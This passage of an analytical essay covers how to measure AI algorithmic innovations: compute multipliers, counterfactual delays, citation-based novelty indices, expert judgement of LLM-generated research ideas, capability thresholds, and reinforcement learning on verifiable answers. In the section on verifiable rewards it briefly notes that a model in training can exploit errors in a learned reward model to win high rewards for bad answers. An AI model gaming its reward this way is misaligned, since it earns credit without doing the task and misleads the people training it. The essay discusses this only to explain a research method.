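The first explanation fits the measurements, in which the two recipes perform almost equally well at budgets of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP. But by the middle of 2020, GPT-3 had reached a budget where the difference mattered, so "soon" here means nearly two years. During that time, several companies repeated the mistake at a larger scale. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and NVIDIA trained a model with 530 billion, both on roughly as much text as GPT-3 or slightly less.

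Some evidence also supports the second explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, which few organisations could have afforded. But in 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the error and identified its causes using only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Knowing what to look for made their task much easier, but their result still suggests that a team with a modest budget could have found the mistake earlier if it had doubted the original recipe.

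The counterfactual delay is how much longer the error would have lasted after March 2022 if Hoffmann and colleagues had not found it, rather than these two years. Nobody can observe that delay, because their paper corrected the error. If Byrnes's first explanation is the main one, the delay would probably have been short, because every larger training run made the mistake more costly. If the expense was the main obstacle, the delay depends on whether another company would have paid for the experiments.

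### Twenty graduate students

In 2018 Christiano considered how quickly researchers could make up for a missing generation of AI ideas. He imagined smart graduate students from 1990 who had the hardware, data and software tools of 2017 and a large budget, but none of the AI research in between. He argued that they would soon get close to the state of the art in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards. He found it plausible that 20 good students could do it in three years.

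He was more confident about a version in which the students could also ask one yes-or-no question a month, such as whether to explore a certain approach. He thought they would more likely than not succeed with that help. Over three years they would get 36 answers, which he considered a huge advantage but not a substitute for a major theoretical insight. He did not expect them to set records, because that takes a lot of work on each problem. He was less sure about systems that generate images and text.

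If Christiano is right, the field spent most of the 27 years between 1990 and 2017 waiting for hardware, data and tools, and the ideas themselves took little extra time. The researcher jefftk interviewed similarly claimed that researchers in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached the 2017 state of AI within ten to twenty years. The two estimates differ partly because Christiano's students start with backpropagation, which researchers in the 1950s would have had to invent.

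Christiano's evidence was that he had independently thought of two well-known algorithms while writing about AI safety. They were the method behind AlphaGo Zero and the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. This suggests that in the 2010s, someone else would soon have found those ideas. It is weaker evidence about students from 1990, because Christiano knew the research that led up to both.

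The strongest evidence against the claim would be an important idea that needed only 1990 technology but took decades to find, even though many people looked for it. Residual connections might qualify, but on balance they fit Christiano's view better. Researchers knew by the early 1990s that networks with many layers were hard to train, and the shortcuts that largely solved this for image recognition came only in 2015. But very deep networks were of little use without large datasets and fast chips, and two teams then found similar solutions at about the same time.

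His thought experiment may also give the students more help than it seems to. By 2017, standard software could run backpropagation automatically on almost any network, and its built-in functions reflected years of experience about what works. Large image collections existed because someone had guessed that more labelled examples would help. The students would learn a good deal from both about which approaches had succeeded. A fairer test would give them the chips and the raw data but make them write their own software, and three years might then be too short.

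Christiano thought the main uncertainty was whether there were too many small things to work out, more than whether the students would miss a big insight. Byrnes describes two broader schools of thought on this. One, which he loosely associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine learning problem quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other holds that there are a great many improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together make a difference of several orders of magnitude. If the second school is right, 20 students working for three years, or 60 person-years, would not be nearly enough.

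Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first school. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's recipe, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to less than 10×. He adds that he is not an expert in this area and that one example is weak evidence. His estimate leaves out better data and new kinds of training, which the students would also have had to work out.

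### When growing compute shortens the delay

Forethought argues that an innovation can have both a very large multiplier and a short delay if its multiplier grows with scale, since that growth also makes it easier to notice as training runs get bigger. Suppose a careless first attempt at an idea loses nine-tenths of its benefit. An idea worth 3× would then look like 0.3×, and most researchers would give up on it. Once larger training runs had raised its multiplier to 30×, the same careless attempt would still be worth 3×, more than enough to beat a well-tuned baseline.

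Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even an awful implementation would be obviously better than an LSTM, because it might still reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100, if not 1,000. Researchers would need less judgement to see that they had found something, and more of them would have enough compute to try. Forethought concludes that if compute kept growing, slowing research would do less than expected to hold back scale-dependent ideas.

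An idea whose benefit grows with compute is worth more the later somebody finds it. Forethought imagines one that would give a 3× gain today and a 100× gain later. How long that increase would take depends on how steeply the gain grows with compute. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer over the LSTM, going from 3× to 100× would take about 270,000 times as much compute, or nine years if compute budgets grew fourfold every year.

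A multiplier that grows during the delay also raises the score. With a constant multiplier of 3×, a nine-year delay scores ln(3) × 9, or about 10. If the multiplier instead climbs steadily on a log scale from 3× to 100× over those nine years, its average logarithm is 2.85 and the score is about 26. If Forethought is right, though, a delay that long is unlikely, because somebody would have noticed the idea well before it was worth 100×.

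Larger compute budgets would make a good idea easier to recognise, but someone still has to think of it and try it. Laboratories that screen ideas on small models could keep rejecting it even as their largest training runs grew. Compute might also grow more slowly without the idea. Companies spent heavily on bigger training runs partly because transformers kept improving with scale. They might have spent less on LSTMs, so the budgets that would have made the transformer obvious could have taken many more years to arrive. Slower compute growth is less of a concern for the correction to Kaplan's recipe, since companies were already building larger models with the faulty version.

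## Judging how new the idea is

Neither the compute multiplier nor the counterfactual delay depends on how original an idea is, so people have to judge conceptual novelty separately. They do this mainly to give credit, but also to predict which ideas will turn out to be important, on the assumption that original ones are more likely to.

### Three meanings of "new"

A new principle is a mechanism that nobody in the field had described before. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 account of backpropagation comes close, although engineers had used a related method for about a decade. A new combination joins known parts in a way nobody had tried, as the transformer did.

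A new demonstration shows that a known method works far better than people had thought. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a convolutional network called AlexNet. Such networks dated from the 1980s, but theirs was unusually large, and they used graphics chips to train it on over a million labelled photographs. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

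A method can be new in different ways at different times. Backpropagation was new as a principle in 1970 and as a demonstration in 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed what a network trained with it could learn.

Whether an idea counts as new also depends on how you describe it. Researchers had been using attention for translation for three years when the transformer appeared, but doing so without recurrence was new. Anyone judging novelty should therefore write down the description before searching for precedents.

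### Two classifications from the study of technology

In his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr divided inventions into microinventions and macroinventions. *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, 2021) quotes his definitions. Microinventions are "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques", while a macroinvention is "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent", that appears more or less from nothing.

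In *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, Mokyr (1997) later suggested other ways to recognise a breakthrough. He liked the notion that pathbreaking inventions let people do something previously impossible, such as flying or preventing infectious disease. He also contrasted inventions that open doors with those that fill gaps.

The transformer isn't a macroinvention by the 1990 definition, because it had several clear precedents. The case that it made new advances possible is much stronger, since people have spent years refining it and have used it to build systems with abilities that earlier language models lacked. Nuvolari and colleagues treat radical novelty and influence on later technology as joint features of macroinventions, so their definition doesn't determine how to classify an invention that has only one of the two.

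They also tested the distinction on all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by how often it appeared in the engineering and legal literature of the time, how often modern histories of technology mention it, and how often biographical dictionaries mention its inventor. The highest-scoring patents did not cluster in time, which fits Mokyr's view that chance plays a large part in macroinventions. The rest clustered after major breakthroughs. However, all three scores measure how well known a patent or its inventor became. A small conceptual step that made its inventor famous would count as a macroinvention, so the result is better evidence about important inventions than about original ones.

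The second classification is based on what changed inside the invention. Henderson and Clark (1990) argued in *Architectural Innovation* that dividing innovations into incremental and radical leaves out two important kinds. They classified each innovation by whether it replaces the core ideas behind a product's components and whether it changes how the components fit together.

| | Core ideas kept | Core ideas replaced |
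|---|---|---|
| Links between components kept | Incremental | Modular |
| Links between components changed | Architectural | Radical |

They illustrate the categories with a company that makes large ceiling fans. A better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because its blade, motor and controls are much the same but interact differently in a small housing. Their example of a modular innovation is replacing analogue telephones with digital ones.

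The transformer fits best under architectural innovation, because Vaswani and colleagues built it mostly by rearranging existing parts. You could also call it radical, because it dropped the core idea of the networks it replaced, which was reading one token at a time. Henderson and Clark expected such cases and described their categories as matters of degree.

Their classification is useful because it separates the size of the conceptual change from its consequences. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors began selling small copiers that required little new science. Xerox had invented the core technologies, but it took almost eight years to produce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark argue that a company's habits and lines of communication come to reflect how the parts of its product fit together, so it is slow to notice when that knowledge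 is out of date. Something similar happened to individual researchers after 2017, when much of what they knew about designing recurrent networks stopped being useful, although their knowledge of optimisers and tokenizers remained useful.

### The disruption index

Citation measures avoid relying on anyone's opinion of an idea. The best known is the disruption index, or CD index. It rests on the assumption that if a paper makes its sources obsolete, later papers will cite it without them, and if it builds on its sources, later papers will cite them together. To calculate it:

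1. List the sources that the paper cites.
2. Collect all the papers published in the next few years, usually five, that cite the paper or any of its sources.
3. Count those that cite only the paper (F), those that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources (B), and those that cite a source but not the paper (R).
4. Calculate D = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

The index lies between −1 and 1. If 60 papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

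Now suppose the paper had also cited a popular textbook, so that the number of papers citing only its sources was 320 instead of 20. The index drops to 40/400, or 0.1, although the idea is the same. This is a serious problem in machine learning. The transformer paper cites the papers on Adam and residual connections, which tens of thousands of papers on other subjects also cite. Each of those papers moves the transformer paper's score closer to zero unless it cites the transformer paper too.

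Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index mostly captures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited source, much as light bulbs displaced candles, rather than innovation in any absolute sense. The transformer displaced the recurrent translator, but its most-cited sources include the papers on Adam and residual connections, two methods it used rather than displaced.

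Researchers have also checked the index against papers that experts consider important. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, a 2023 review, describes several tests of whether disruption scores can distinguish milestone and Nobel Prize papers from ordinary ones. Simple citation counts do this well too, because milestone papers receive more citations. Pasin and Sixt (2023) wrote in *Dimensions* that there was no general agreement on how reliable these indices are.

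### Has science become less disruptive?

The index became famous through *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), in which Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents across fields had become steadily less disruptive, with the steepest falls in the earlier decades. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covered about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. For papers, the average index fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field.

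Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) replied in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of this decline comes from missing data. If a database has no references for a paper, the index can't count later papers that cite its sources, so B and R are both zero. The index is then F/F, which is 1 if anyone cites the paper. The score of the paper in the earlier example would rise from 0.4 to 1 if the database lost its reference list.

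This can produce a trend even when the science hasn't changed. Suppose that papers with complete records average 0.02 every year, and that 10% of papers in an early year have no recorded references. That year's average is 0.118. If better record-keeping later reduces the share to 2%, the average falls by about two thirds, to 0.04.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the Web of Science, one of the databases behind the original study. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the charts, but they were still in the averages. Removing the entries that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. In another database, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. When Holst and colleagues looked up a random sample of such entries, they found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents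 actually cited earlier work.

Park and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of error by shuffling the citations at random and comparing the results. But shuffling doesn't change how many references each paper has, so a paper with no references still has none and still scores 1. The shuffled data therefore showed almost the same decline as the real data.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of the research, points out that Holst and colleagues' corrected models still show a statistically significant decline in disruptiveness for both papers and patents. That is weaker support than it sounds, because with tens of millions of papers, even a tiny decline can be statistically significant. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists many more studies that found a decline, including one of 29 million articles in which the average index fell from 0.09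 in 1950 to 0.03 in 2016. However, studies that use the same index and similar databases can share errors.

Park and colleagues also found that the words in titles had become less varied, and that authors increasingly reused combinations of words from earlier titles. Missing references can't explain these changes. But a study of more than six million US patents found that the disruption index fell steadily while a measure based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy. Some decline in originality is plausible, but missing data probably account for most of the drop first reported for papers.

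### Unusual combinations

Another citation measure looks for new combinations instead of displacement. Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced it in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), a study of 17.9 million papers. They worked as follows:

1. List every pair of journals in a paper's references.
2. Count how often each pair appears together in the references of all papers published that year.
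3. Shuffle the citations at random many times to find how often the pair would appear together by chance.
4. Subtract the chance figure from the real one and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled results. This gives a z-score.
5. Take the paper's median z-score as a measure of how conventional it is overall, and its 10th percentile as a measure of its most unusual combinations.

If two journals appear together 50 times when chance would give 80, with a standard deviation of 10, the z-score is −3, so the pair is unusual. Two journals in the same specialty might appear together 500 times when chance would give 100.

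Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper among the 5% most cited. Papers that were highly conventional overall but included some unusual combinations were hits about 9% of the time, nearly double the average. Papers with only one of these features did about as well as the average paper, and those with neither were hits about 2% of the time. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding some novelty to otherwise familiar work leads to more citations.

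The transformer roughly fits that description, but the method would probably miss what was unusual about it. Machine learning researchers publish in a few large conferences that cover many subjects. The papers on attention, Adam and residual connections came from these conferences, so citing them together looks ordinary.

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) applied both kinds of measure to AI papers. All-industry teams were more likely to write highly cited and disruptive papers, and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. All-academic teams were more likely to write papers with atypical combinations. If these measures are roughly right, the most unusual AI research and the strongest models tend to come from different kinds of teams.

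### Asking experts

People can also judge novelty directly, and two linked experiments show how well they do it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, factuality and bias. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, only about 200 of which were distinct, and ranked them. It then supplied one idea on the same topic as each human idea.

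A third set contained AI ideas that one of the researchers had picked by hand. A language model rewrote every idea in the same style so that reviewers couldn't tell who had written it. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring the ideas from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
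| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |

Si and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in novelty whether they treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation, but not in feasibility or expected effectiveness. The human ideas may not have been the experts' best, since 37 of the 49 experts came up with theirs on the spot, and on average the experts ranked their ideas at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

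The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split them at random into two halves and checked whether one half's top and bottom quarters of ideas matched the other half's scores. They matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 72% for language model papers submitted to a 2024 conference, probably because those reviewers could see results. The best language model judge did no better than the reviewers, agreeing with the experts 53% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites later work in which reviews written by language models focused less on novelty than expert reviews.

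In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the first experiment, 19 from humans and 24 from the AI system. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

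| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, although the remaining gap between the two could be due to chance. In most cases, the proposals' scores were only weakly related to those of the resulting papers, so reviewers could not reliably tell which proposals would lead to good papers.

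The fall in novelty scores is the strangest result, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original. The second group of reviewers may have recognised familiar methods once they could see the details and the code, or poor results may have made the ideas seem less interesting. Either way, a proposal's novelty score partly reflects what the reviewer hopes it will achieve.

Both experiments covered only prompting ideas that one person could test within three months, and the AI system used a model from mid-2024. They are therefore poor evidence about how original current models are, but better evidence about expert judgement, because experts still have the same difficulty judging untested ideas.

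### When novelty and effect come apart

Some very small conceptual changes have had large effects, such as the correction to Kaplan's recipe, which changed only a ratio. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is even simpler. Other researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google instead showed models a few worked examples, without any further training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of Google's PaLM model rose from 18% to 57%.

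Capsule networks are an example of the opposite. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton presented their version in 2017, at the same conference as the transformer. In an ordinary network, each unit outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units that outputs a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as angle. Capsules for parts, such as a nose and a mouth, each predict the position of the whole face, and the network strengthens the connections where the predictions agree.

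Many researchers admired the idea of capsules, and the paper has thousands of citations. Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.25%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6%, while the best convolutional networks of the time were below 4%. Capsules never became a standard part of leading image systems.

People disagree about why capsules didn't catch on. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google argued that existing chips and software ran capsules inefficiently because engineers had designed both for the operations in ordinary networks. If so, a good idea may have failed because it didn't suit the available tools. The same year, Inyoung Paik and colleagues tested five methods for setting the connections between capsules and found that these often did worse than uniform or random connections. This suggests that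 a central part of the idea didn't work as intended. Both explanations could be true, but only the first gives much reason to try capsules again on better hardware.

Novelty may predict how uncertain an idea's effect is better than it predicts how large the effect will be. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan looked for papers from 2001 that cited pairs of journals nobody had cited together before. The most novel papers had more variable citation counts and were more likely to be among the top 1% most cited in the long run, but they received fewer citations in the first few years. A laboratory that judges ideas by their early reception would tend to undervalue the most original ones.

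These results concern citations, so they don't show that original ideas in AI save more compute. Researchers could test that by having experts score a list of innovations for novelty before anyone measures their compute multipliers, then checking whether the scores and multipliers are related. The few components that Gundlach and colleagues measured don't suggest such a link, since moving the normalisation saved more compute than rotary positions, which were a more original idea.

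## Measuring what the idea lets systems do

Developers care about loss because a model with lower loss usually does better at tasks people want done. But innovations can rank differently on loss than on downstream capability, because loss is an average over every token in the test text, while success at a task may depend on only a few tokens.

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a sum. An innovation that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80% lowers the average loss by 0.001 × ln 4, or about 0.0014. A second innovation that does nothing for arithmetic but makes every other correct token 1% more probable lowers the loss by about 0.01. The second innovation reduces the loss about seven times as much, but it leaves the model no better at adding.

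Loss also doesn't reflect most of what developers do after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, developers train it to follow instructions or to work through a problem before answering, rather than to predict web pages better.

### Thresholds

Capability can also jump when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets 10% of steps wrong completes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

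| Error per step | Success on 20 steps | Number of steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 5% | 36% | 14 |
| 1% | 82% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 138 |

Halving the error from 10% to 5% triples the success rate, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate only from 82% to 90%. The same idea could therefore look like a breakthrough or a tweak, depending on how good the system already was. Task length matters just as much, since going from 1% to 0.5% on a 200-step task would raise success from 13% to 37%. Each halving of the error doubles the task length in the last column, so someone who measured progress that way would rate the improvements from 10% to 5% and from 1% to 0.5% equally.

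In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used this kind of reasoning to explain reports that large language models suddenly gain abilities at a certain size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that nonlinear or discontinuous scores make abilities seem to appear suddenly, while linear or continuous scores show smooth, predictable improvement. For example, an exact-match score on a long sum gives no credit until every digit is right. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

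Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of partly trained models on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The scores included the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. With four options, giving each an equal probability scores 0.75, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 0. Both scores are continuous, but like accuracy, they improved only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

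This result weakens Schaeffer's argument less than it appears to. If a question takes several steps of reasoning, even a continuous score based on the final answer can stay flat while the steps improve.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training the same small model on addition from many random starting points. The results fell into two separate groups, even under a continuous score. If this is common, the difference between one run with an innovation and one without it may be mostly due to luck.

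Schaeffer's argument probably explains many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. A program with a fatal bug is of little use to someone who needs it to work, even if it is much closer to correct than the last attempt. Continuous scores are better for forecasting because they can show progress before a jump, but when the task itself is all or nothing, a pass-or-fail score is a better way to judge effects.

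### Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers

The most important recent innovation that doesn't show up in loss is reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought thinks that, combined with chain-of-thought reasoning, it has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. A common version works like this:

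1. A pretrained model writes several solutions to the same problem, often 8 or 16, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For computer code, the program runs a set of tests.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in above-average solutions more probable and those in below-average solutions less probable.
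5. The updated model writes new solutions, and the process repeats.

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Nearly all of this existed before. In 1992, Ronald Williams published the basic rule for making rewarded outputs more probable. In 2017, John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Developers later used PPO for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the newer method as the same objective with the reward model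 replaced. Work on chain-of-thought prompting had already shown that models do better when they write out their reasoning. A DeepSeek paper introduced the scheme of comparing solutions within a group in early 2024.

Replacing the reward model matters because a learned reward model is only an approximation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a model in training can exploit errors in that approximation to earn high rewards for bad answers. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, always gives the same answer the same score, and takes very little compute. But it works only for tasks with checkable answers, which rules out most open-ended requests.

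In Henderson and Clark's classification, this is closest to a modular innovation, since it replaces one component and leaves most of the connections between the others unchanged. It was also a new demonstration, because few people expected such a simple reward to improve reasoning so much. Someone judging only by conceptual novelty would rank it well below the transformer.

The method may also have needed better models than earlier ones. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight solutions has only a 0.8% chance of containing a correct one. If the model solves it once in ten attempts, the chance is 57%. Forethought therefore suspects that the method is scale-dependent, but nobody has measured how its compute multiplier changes with training compute.

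### Converting the gain into compute

Researchers can estimate a compute multiplier from test scores instead of loss, as Ho and Berg did in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). Reasoning models are trained, mainly with the method above, to think at length before answering.

Researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test score for one company's ordinary models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute the reasoning model's ordinary version had used.

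The curve becomes a straight line if you replace each score s with its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)). Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 1.1 to the log-odds. If reasoning training raises a score from 50% to 75%, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.1, so the multiplier is 10. If the true slope were 0.8 instead of 1.1, the multiplier would be about 24. Small errors in the fit therefore cause large errors in the estimate, and Ho and Berg had few models to fit.

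On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimated multiplier for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o was about 9×. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

They thought this gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a much larger gain for the transformer at 2017 budgets, but they based that estimate on loss, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

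Some of the 10× comes from using more compute on each answer. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and half to this longer thinking, which on a log scale means roughly 3× each.

The added cost of answers can eventually outweigh the saving in training. Suppose an ordinary model costs $100 million to train and 1 cent per answer, while its reasoning version costs $120 million and 15 cents per answer. Matching the reasoning version's scores with a larger ordinary model would take ten times the training compute, which would cost $1 billion. That model would be about three times larger, so each answer would cost about 3 cents. The reasoning version is cheaper overall than the larger model for about the first 7 billion answers, and more expensive after that.

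The estimate has other problems. Outsiders don't know for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which probably made their estimate too low. Some test questions may have been in the training data, which could make it too high.

The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did much better at competition mathematics, but barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. The 10× figure is therefore a fair summary only for mathematics and science tests with clear answers.

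### New abilities or old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or draws out ones it already had. If it only draws them out, much of the credit belongs to pretraining.

The usual test lets the model try each problem many times. The pass@k score is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

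On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the easier one.

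Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several model families, on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

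Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model already gave fairly high probability to the solutions the trained model wrote. By contrast, distillation, which trained a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, improved the small model's results at every number of attempts.

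Several replies accept these measurements but dispute the conclusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point to a threshold effect. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, but if training raises each step to 70%, that rate rises to 17%. They trained models only on single steps in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on these longer problems was close to the product of the success rates on the steps, and the models began to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

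Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model would solve it less than about 2.3% of the time, a limit based on seeing no success in 128 attempts. But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues sometimes allowed 1,024 attempts, so they would probably say the base model could already solve the problem.

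Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the average hides real gains. Some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. Most of the decline came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, the average score on two mathematics tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

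They then updated the model only on problems where all eight of its solutions had failed. They could do this because their version of the method still penalises wrong answers when there is no right one to compare them with. On difficult tests, the resulting model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the base model. This is better evidence for new abilities than the tracking result, since 256 failed attempts at a problem may just be bad luck. But the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters and a single set of training problems.

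Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which parts of a solution account for the gain from reinforcement learning. The training had raised a small model's score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

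This suggests the base model already had most of what it needed to write a good solution. But each substituted token affects everything written after it, and the mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Much of mathematical skill may be knowing which approach to take at a few decisive points.

The evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that, for small models trained in the standard way, most of the gain comes from solving more reliably what the base model could already solve occasionally. The later work shows that the method can do more than this when the training problems are just beyond what the model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar consensus that the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. We can't infer much from these experiments about the largest commercial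 models, which are far bigger and may have had much more of this training.

The distinction makes little difference to many users, because someone who can't tell which of 256 answers is correct gains a great deal from a model that is usually right the first time. It matters more for forecasting. If the training only draws out existing abilities, its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps adding new ones.

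### Whether better data is an idea

Better data counts as an innovation under the definition used so far, because it changes how developers train a model without using more compute. But better data can come from a new method, such as a way to filter web pages, or from new material, such as thousands of worked solutions that a company pays experts to write. The method is much more like an insight, because a rival that hears about it can copy it but would have to pay for its own material.

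Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers used to train on web text with little selection. They now process it heavily, add text written by other models, and tailor both to the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. On this view, better data can make a recent model far more capable than an older one of almost the same design.

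The direct way to test this is to train models with old and new recipes on both old and new data. An experiment published in September 2026 used one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The data ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to Ultra-FineWeb, which comes from a much larger crawl of the web. Every model used the same tokenizer and passage length, and the largest training budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP.

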